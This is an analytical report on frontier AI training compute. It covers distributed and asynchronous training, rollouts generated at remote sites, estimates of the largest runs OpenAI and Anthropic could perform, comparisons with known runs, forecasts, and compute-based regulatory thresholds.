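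*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in the test over real distances, Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links ran at 2–5 Gb/s, and training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. If the model were split into 24 fragments, as in Google's other experiments, each fragment would be 8 gigabits at 16 bits per weight and take 1.6 to 4 seconds to send. The paper's bandwidth figures for eight data centers, 0.84 Gb/s for the new method and 198 Gb/s for ordinary training, come from simulations.

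### The largest public demonstrations

Avraham and colleagues used even looser connections to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. They trained it on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections. Each machine held only one section of the model, and compression reduced the traffic between sections about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

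Pluralis-8B came close to the quality of a reference model trained in one place, but the contributors' chips processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized H100 cluster. If that ratio held for a frontier lab, 100,000 H100e linked this way would do the work of 63,000 in a normal cluster. A lab's own sites have much better links and more reliable hardware, so they should lose less efficiency.

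Suppose a lab trained a model with 32 billion weights on two clusters 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25 Gb/s link. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 512 gigabits, so sending it once takes about 20 seconds. The distance adds only about 0.07 seconds, the time light takes to cover it in fiber. If each training step took 20 seconds and the clusters stopped to exchange results after every step, they would be idle half the time. If they exchanged results every 100 steps, they would be idle only about 1% of the time. With a faster link, the lab could train a somewhat larger model without more idle time.

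| Test | Weights | Link speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 150 million | 0.58–0.94 Gb/s, emulated |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Mostly home and office internet connections |
| Google, four US regions | 12 billion | 2–5 Gb/s |

A model with 5 trillion weights would be more than 400 times the size of Google's, the largest in the table, and sending it over the same links would take at least 4.4 hours. The gap in total computation is larger. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI implies that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 19,000 times as much. It called Grok 4 the largest run to date when it published its 10-gigawatt design.

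The method works at small scale, but nobody has shown publicly that it works for a frontier model. The quality results are good enough that a lab might reasonably try it. It is unclear how well a few very large sites can learn from separate batches, and whether small errors build up in a run with thousands of times as much computation. A lab that can afford fast links between its sites avoids both questions by training synchronously. Douillard describes the work as preparation for future generations of models and doesn't mention a Gemini model trained this way.

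### Sending rollouts instead of gradients

Reinforcement learning can use distant chips without changing how the model learns from a batch of data. A lab can divide the work between one central cluster and any number of other sites:

1. The central cluster sends the current weights to the other sites.
2. Each site uses its copy of the model to generate rollouts, such as attempts to write a program or solve a mathematics problem.
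3. A grader scores the rollouts, for example by running the program against tests.
4. The sites send the rollouts and scores back.
5. The central cluster uses them to update the weights, and the loop continues.

Only the last step needs a contiguous cluster.

The center sends far more data to the other sites than it receives from them. Suppose each update uses 10,000 rollouts of 30,000 tokens, and each token takes 8 bytes, half for the token itself and half for the probability the model gave it. The rollouts total 2.4 gigabytes, or about 19 gigabits. A model with 5 trillion weights is 80,000 gigabits at 16 bits per weight. Over a 100 Gb/s link, sending the weights out takes 13 minutes, while the rollouts come back in a fifth of a second. Each site needs to receive the weights only once, because it can copy them to its other chips over its own network.

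Distance therefore hardly matters, because a hundredth of a second of extra delay is negligible for a rollout that takes several minutes. Different types of chip can also work side by side, since each runs the model at its own pace and a slower chip returns fewer rollouts. Anthropic could generate rollouts on Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips for a model that it updates on just one of them. Its engineers would still need to make the model run well on each type of chip, but they already do that to serve customers.

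An interruption also wastes little work. If a chip becomes unavailable, the lab loses at most the rollouts in progress on it, and another chip can continue them if the software has saved the text generated so far. That is why *RLBoost* can use spot chips to generate rollouts.

Memory limits how small a site can be. Even at 8 bits per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights needs 5 terabytes, while the two-GPU machines that *RLBoost* uses each have 160 gigabytes of memory. A frontier lab would need to join many such machines with a fairly fast network to run one copy of the model. Complete racks are a much better fit, and a lab that rents whole buildings has plenty of them.

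### What stale weights cost

The central cluster keeps updating the weights while other sites are still generating rollouts, so the rollouts come from an older version of the model. If the cluster makes an update every 5 minutes, new weights take 13 minutes to arrive, and a long rollout takes 20 minutes, the rollout is between six and seven updates old when it returns. It would still be four updates old if everything ran at one site and the weights arrived instantly, so distance causes less than half of the lag in this example.

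A lab could avoid the lag by pausing the central cluster until new rollouts arrive. Each cycle would then take 38 minutes, and the cluster would work for only 5 of them, or 13%. Even at a single site, it would work only 20% of the time. Labs therefore have a good reason to accept some staleness whether or not their chips are far apart.

Old rollouts are less useful because they show what a previous version of the model would do. The updated model might already avoid the mistakes in them, or make new ones. Training software can partly correct for this by comparing how likely the old and new versions are to produce the same text. If the old version gave a token a probability of 50% and the new one gives it 25%, that token counts half as much in the update.

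The correction fails when the two versions differ too much. If the new model is 0.1% less likely to produce each token, it is 37% as likely to produce a 1,000-token rollout and less than a trillionth as likely to produce a 30,000-token one. Software can instead correct each token separately and cap extreme values, but this makes the correction inexact. It can also discard rollouts above a certain age, which wastes the compute that produced them. Chips that round numbers differently add a similar error, because they can give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

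For the same lag, old weights should cause a smaller loss in reinforcement learning than the 11.7% that Shin and colleagues measured for asynchronous pretraining, though the loss depends on how quickly the model is changing. In their test, the old weights affected the gradients themselves, whereas in reinforcement learning the central cluster calculates every gradient with current weights and only the data is old.

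A faster link reduces the part of the lag that comes from distance. At 400 Gb/s, the weights would arrive in just over 3 minutes, and the rollouts would be fewer than five updates old. Synchronous training of the same model across two sites would need at least ten times as much bandwidth.

### How much of the work is rollouts

The share of reinforcement learning that a lab can move to other sites depends on how much of it is generating rollouts. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, while training on a token takes about 6 because it also includes the backward pass. If the lab trains once on every token it generates, generating rollouts takes a quarter of the total FLOP.

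Their share is larger if the lab discards some rollouts. It might discard ones that are too old, or ones for tasks the model always solves or always fails, because the model learns little from such tasks.

Rollouts also use chips less efficiently than training. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read weights from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. The last column assumes that rollouts achieve a third of the utilization of training.

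| Tokens generated per token used for training | Rollouts' share of FLOP | Rollouts' share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 77% | 91% |

These shares apply only to reinforcement learning, whose share of a training run varies widely between models. In Epoch AI's GPT-5 example, post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining for one model and up to 10% for another. A lab that uses so little compute for reinforcement learning can't use many distant chips this way. But Epoch expects much of the compute in its 10-gigawatt design to go to rollouts and synthetic data.

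### A run larger than its largest cluster

A training run can use more compute than its central cluster supplies if other sites generate the rollouts. For example, a cluster of 330,000 H100e, about as many as a full two-tier network of GB200s at Abilene could connect, performs about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. Suppose the lab uses it for 60 days of pretraining and 40 days of reinforcement learning, while other sites generate all the rollouts at 10% utilization.

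| | No other sites | 1 token generated per token trained on | 3 tokens generated per token trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e at other sites | 0 | 330,000 | 990,000 |
| FLOP from the central cluster | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| FLOP from other sites | 0 | 0.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Total | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

In the last column, the run uses four times as many chips as the central cluster has, but does only 1.4 times as much arithmetic as the cluster does alone, because the other chips work for 40 of the 100 days and at a third of the cluster's utilization. A lab could therefore truthfully say it trained a model on 1.3 million H100e, and an outsider who put that number into the formula for run size would get about 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost three times the actual amount.

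The first column isn't quite a fair comparison, because a lab without other sites would have to generate rollouts on the central cluster, leaving less time there for pretraining or updating the weights. Moving rollouts elsewhere adds compute and also frees the best-connected chips for work that needs them.

Synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes to train a later one, is even easier to generate at a distance. The model writing the text doesn't change, so the chips don't need new weights every few minutes. They can also do the work months before training begins. Writing 10 trillion tokens with a model that uses 400 billion weights for each token would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of the run in the example. At 10% utilization, 10,000 H100e could finish it in about 47 days. If the lab kept only a tenth of the text, it would need ten times as much compute for the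 same amount of data.

Whether this work belongs to the same run depends partly on how the run is defined. Rollouts clearly belong, since they happen during training and the updates depend on them. Synthetic data is less clear, because a lab may use it for several models. Epoch AI counted synthetic data separately from final training runs in its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. By that method, a lab that moved compute from pretraining to synthetic data would appear to have made its final run smaller, even if it used just as much compute on the model.

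## Estimating the largest run a lab can perform

Two limits determine how many chips a lab can put into one run. The lab has to be willing to take the chips away from customers and experiments, and a fast enough network has to join them. Whichever limit is lower gives the number of usable chips:

**usable chips = the smaller of (fleet × share the lab can spare) and (chips that one cluster or set of linked sites can join)**

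The size of a run is the number of H100e it uses multiplied by the peak speed of each, the utilization and the duration. Unless stated otherwise, the estimates below assume 8-bit arithmetic, 30% utilization and 100 days. Each H100e then contributes 5.13 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a million of them could complete a run of about 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Utilization is averaged over the whole run, including time lost to failures, so a run that reaches 40% while it is working but works only three quarters of the time averages 30%.

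The share of its compute a lab can spare for one run is a judgment. The estimates use a third for an ordinary large run, in line with GPT-4.5, and half as an upper figure.

An estimate of the second limit naturally starts with the largest site that only this lab uses. It should count only the buildings that the site's network connects. It can include a second site if a fast link probably connects the two.

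### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, H100e | 1,743,000 | 1,190,000 |
| A third of the fleet | 581,000 | 397,000 |
| Half of the fleet | 872,000 | 595,000 |
| Largest site with no other user | 253,000 (Abilene) | 470,000 (New Carlisle) |
| Largest run if the lab spares a third | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Largest run if the lab spares half | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
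| Whole fleet in one run | 8.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The size of the Abilene site limited OpenAI's largest run, since OpenAI could have spared more than twice as many chips as the site had. Anthropic was limited by how much compute it could spare, because New Carlisle held 40% of its fleet and a run filling the site would have taken about two thirds of its research compute. Anthropic could still have done a larger run than OpenAI, even though its fleet was about a third smaller.

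If OpenAI had all of Fairwater Atlanta, its limit was 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead, about the same as Anthropic's. The figure for New Carlisle assumes that Amazon's network connected all the buildings there, which Amazon hasn't confirmed.

With 16-bit arithmetic, the runs in the table would be half as large at the same utilization. The reduction is probably smaller, because 16-bit runs tend to reach higher utilization. At 45% utilization, which Meta reached in a test on 98,000 H100s, Abilene would perform 9.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about three quarters of the 8-bit figure, though failures would lower this total.

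### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the estimates in which each lab spares a third of its fleet.

| Change | OpenAI, 10²⁷ FLOP | Anthropic, 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fleet at either end of its 90% interval | 1.3 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Lab spares 25% or 50% | 1.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Site's capacity is off by a factor of 1.3 | 1.0–1.7 | 1.9–2.0 |
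| Site's newest buildings weren't open yet | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Lab links a second site | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Utilization of 20% or 40% | 0.87–1.7 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Run lasts 60 or 260 days | 0.78–3.4 | 1.2–5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilization | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Duration has the widest range of any input for both labs. For OpenAI, the next most important question is which chips it can connect. If OpenAI had all of Fairwater Atlanta, linking it to Abilene would more than double the size of the run, even with the 4% loss of speed from Nvidia's long-distance test. For Anthropic, linking New Carlisle to the Amazon site in Canton, Mississippi, would make no difference unless Anthropic also devoted more of its fleet to the run.

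OpenAI's largest run would stay the same if its fleet were anywhere from 28% smaller to 26% larger than the central estimate. The size of Anthropic's fleet matters more, but some of the uncertainty about it has little effect on the largest run. Epoch AI tested assumptions that Trainium2 chips drew 20% or 80% of Anthropic's power, instead of about half. That moved the fleet estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e, which would change the largest run from 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

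Suppose the estimate of a site's capacity could be off by a factor of 1.3, utilization by 1.4 and duration by 1.6. If all three errors were in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 2.9. Independent errors partly cancel, and they are usually combined by adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root, which gives a factor of about 1.9 here. An estimate for a known site is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two, provided the analyst is right about the number format and which chips the network connects.

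### The largest runs at the end of 2026

Epoch AI now estimates Abilene's capacity at 1,019,000 H100e and New Carlisle's at 818,000. The fleet sizes are much less certain, so the table is based on the assumption that each fleet has grown three- to fourfold in a year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, million H100e | 5.2–7.0 | 3.6–4.8 |
| A third of the fleet, million H100e | 1.7–2.3 | 1.2–1.6 |
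| Largest run at one site | 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Abilene) | 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP (New Carlisle) |
| Largest run on linked sites | About 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP (with all of Fairwater Atlanta) | 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP (with two sites in Mississippi) |
| Whole fleet in one run | 27–36 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 18–24 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The capacity of a single site now limits the largest run at both labs. The share of its chips that a lab can spare would be the tighter limit only if it were below 15–20% at OpenAI or 17–23% at Anthropic. Serving customers may also take up less of a fleet than the fleet's H100e count suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But demand has grown quickly too, so it isn't clear that the labs have more chips to spare.

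The figure for Abilene could easily be too high. If the run used only the six buildings Oracle had confirmed by September, the largest run would be 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it used only one full two-tier network, it would be 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though Meta's test suggests that the limit is closer to the capacity of the whole site.

These estimates are also for runs that start now and end in March 2027. A 100-day run that ended in late November would have started in August. If it used the 510,000 H100e that Abilene had in late May throughout, it would have reached only 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Models available today come from even older runs, since labs need time to test and release them.

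### How long a run can last

A hundred days is close to the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI reportedly spent training GPT-4, but runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would have lasted about 160 days at the end of 2025 and would last about 230 days now. A 230-day run at Abilene would total about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

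At some point, a lab does better to wait and start later. Suppose it has to finish on a fixed date. A later start leaves less time for training, but the lab can use better algorithms and chips. If these improvements make each day of training *g* times as valuable after a year's wait, then a run that lasts *L* years is worth:

**value of a run = L ÷ gᴸ**

The value is highest when:

**best length in years = 1 ÷ ln g**

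Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so *g* is about 4.05. The best length for a training run is then 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, the 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

| Length of the run | FLOP, compared with 100 days | Value, compared with the best length |
|---|---|---|
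| 100 days | 1 | 71% |
| 160 days | 1.6 | 90% |
| 200 days | 2 | 97% |
| 260 days | 2.6 | 100% |
| 365 days | 3.65 | 94% |
| 540 days | 5.4 | 71% |

A training run's value changes slowly near the best length. A 200-day run uses 23% less computation than a 260-day run but is worth only 3% less, and it frees the lab's chips two months sooner. This may be one reason to expect runs well short of nine months. A run of a year and a half would be worth no more than one of 100 days, because its methods would be so outdated by the end.

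The calculation doesn't fully fit a rented fleet, because a lab with a long contract can't freely exchange its chips for better ones. If only the algorithms improve, the best length for a training run is 10.9 months. If a lab's largest site is growing 3.3-fold a year and the lab can't add the new chips to a run already under way, it gains a lot by waiting, and the best length is only 5.2 months. Epoch ignores this growth because it thinks labs can add chips during a run with some engineering effort.

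Training time can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch separately estimates that the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year and training time grows 1.4-fold, that computation can grow 4.6-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, a lab could maintain the fivefold pace only by raising utilization, linking sites or building faster.

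### Comparison with known runs

Llama 3 405B is a good test of the formula because Meta published both the hardware it used and the total training compute. Training used 16,384 H100s at about 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput. Over the 54 days for which Meta logged interruptions, that comes to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four fifths of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for the whole run. So the formula works when the inputs are known. Predicting the size of a lab's run from its largest site is a harder test.

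The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 1 had roughly 200,000 H100e in the months before xAI released the model in July 2025. At the standard assumptions, the site could have done 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate. The difference could be because xAI trained in 16-bit, used about half the chips, or trained for about 50 days. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but calls them dubious. A run that size was possible but would have needed the entire site for 100 days.

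OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one site. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the run was 63,000 H100s for 122 days, or roughly 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP depending on the number format. Microsoft's Goodyear site, which OpenAI probably used, had about 58,000 H100e in January 2025, the earliest figure in Epoch's data. That is slightly fewer chips than the run seems to have needed, which fits OpenAI's statement that no single cluster had enough compute. However, the number of chips is so uncertain that this could be a coincidence.

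OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 was trained at Abilene and that the site runs GB200 systems. Nvidia says it worked with OpenAI to start up the first cluster of 100,000 GB200s, and calls GPT-5.5 "the product of that infrastructure". It doesn't say where the cluster is, but Abilene's first two buildings hold 100,000 GB200s. Those two buildings could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

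The dates allow a second estimate. The first building opened around late September 2025 and the second around Christmas. Nvidia's engineers had used GPT-5.5 for a few weeks before its release in April 2026, so training had probably finished by the end of March. At 30% utilization, both buildings together could have done 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

GPT-5.5 probably used less than that at Abilene, because Nvidia says the cluster completed several large training runs. OpenAI also doesn't say that every stage took place there. It could have pretrained the model elsewhere and used Abilene for reinforcement learning, so the total might be higher than Abilene's share. The statement supports starting the estimate from the site instead of the fleet, but it doesn't give the size of the run.

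Other analysts' calculations give similar results. Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs, which corresponds to 90 days at 32% of the H100's 8-bit peak. Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the time it took to train GPT-4. If GPT-4 took half as much computation as Llama 3 405B, those 70 runs total 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the method here gives 1.8 × 10²⁷. Most of the difference arises because Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic.

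### Why actual runs are smaller

Grok 4 used about half the compute Colossus 1 could have supplied, and Llama 4 Behemoth used about a third of the chips in Meta's largest cluster. Labs evidently don't routinely use all of their largest site for one run. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year.

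Money doesn't seem to be the main reason. A 100-day run on all of Abilene today would take 2.4 billion H100e-hours, which would cost $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion at the 2025 long-contract price of $1.30 to $1.60 per hour. That is 6–8% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, about the same share that its final runs took in 2024.

A lab might not have enough training data for a run this large. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, the best use of 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be to train a model with 6.6 trillion weights on 130 trillion tokens. Llama 3 405B used about 15.6 trillion. A lab could repeat data, generate synthetic text or make the model larger instead, but it would first want to test whether those methods work at that scale. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because someone has to build the tasks and graders.

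These tests take time and chips, and OpenAI lacked both when it chose a smaller run for GPT-5. A new site also isn't immediately ready for its largest possible run, because engineers have to find the faulty parts, usually while running smaller jobs. Even established sites have idle chips and need maintenance. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically draw an average of only 60–80% of their maximum power.

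A lab's largest actual run will therefore probably be smaller than the maximum it could perform. The few known cases suggest between a third of that maximum and all of it. This range is wide, but using the fleet total would give an even worse prediction.

### Errors from simpler measures

At the end of 2025, estimating a lab's largest possible single-site run from its whole fleet would have overstated it by a factor of almost seven for OpenAI and about two and a half to three for Anthropic. Anthropic could probably have done the larger run, even though it had the smaller fleet.

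Companies can add to this error by announcing chip counts instead of capacity. Anthropic said in 2026 that it used over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve its models. Treating those chips as H100s would overstate their capacity by half.

The largest site is a better guide, but only if the lab can use all of it. In early November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 ranked first at 1,246 megawatts. Its chips together could do a run of 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but at least three AI companies share them, so SpaceXAI's limit is lower by an unknown amount. Using the largest site can also underestimate the largest run if a lab links several sites, as OpenAI may have done for GPT-4.5.

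Yearly spending is the least reliable of the three bases for an estimate. OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. Applying that share to the $16.3 billion it spent in 2025 gives $1.1 billion, enough for a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so this estimate would have been at least four times too high for OpenAI's flagship model that year.

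Estimating a lab's compute from its spending can also mislead, because the price per chip varies. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure has grown from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year, but about half of the latest figure is for expensive short-term capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this expense helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 into a $567 million loss in the third. At $1.45 per H100e-hour, $40 billion a year would pay for about 3.1 million H100e. If the short-term half cost twice as much per chip, it would pay for only 2.4 million.

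### Forecasts

Many forecasts extend the trend in past runs instead of counting chips. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days. Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by five each year gives almost the same figure for mid-2027.

Colossus 2 should be the largest site until the second half of 2027, with about 1.8 million H100e. A lab would need the entire site for about 135 days to reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Several companies share the site, so the trend will probably continue on schedule only if a lab links sites or accepts a considerably longer run. The forecast is more plausible for late 2027 or early 2028, when Epoch expects sites with over 3 million H100e.

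A forecast can also underestimate what labs can do. You's 2025 forecast was that no new pretraining run would use 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, but Abilene had enough chips for one by the end of 2025, at least in 8-bit arithmetic. His forecast may still be right about pretraining, since he was predicting what labs would choose to do and GPT-5.5's size is unknown. Anyone who needs the earliest possible date, such as a government preparing for more capable models, should look at the computing capacity of the sites.

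### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. At the standard assumptions, about 1,950 H100e could reach that threshold in 100 days. Every frontier lab can easily exceed it, so the size of a lab's largest cluster doesn't help predict whether the rule will apply. The fleet total is more useful, because it can be used to estimate how many such models a lab could train. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done about 890 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days if it did nothing else.

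For a threshold near the frontier, the largest cluster matters much more. In December 2025, Abilene could have exceeded a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic, but not with 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilization. A regulator who looked only at OpenAI's total compute would have concluded that the company could train eight such models at once. Splitting the fleet by site would have given a much lower number, because many of the smaller sites couldn't complete a run of that size alone.

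Rules can also apply to the cluster itself. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster that was in a single data center, had a fast internal network, and had a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. About 50,000 H100s exceed that speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A lab could stay below such a limit at every site and still train a large model across several of them. A threshold for the whole run avoids this gap, but it requires adding up the computation at every site, including any that only generated rollouts.

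Regulators may not be able to get these figures from outside sources. When developers disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has looked for models that score at least as well as models whose training is known to have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, such as the original GPT-4. This method becomes less reliable as training techniques improve, because a newer model can get the same score with less computation. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks despite its smaller final run, so a regulator who judged by scores alone would probably have misjudged which run was larger.
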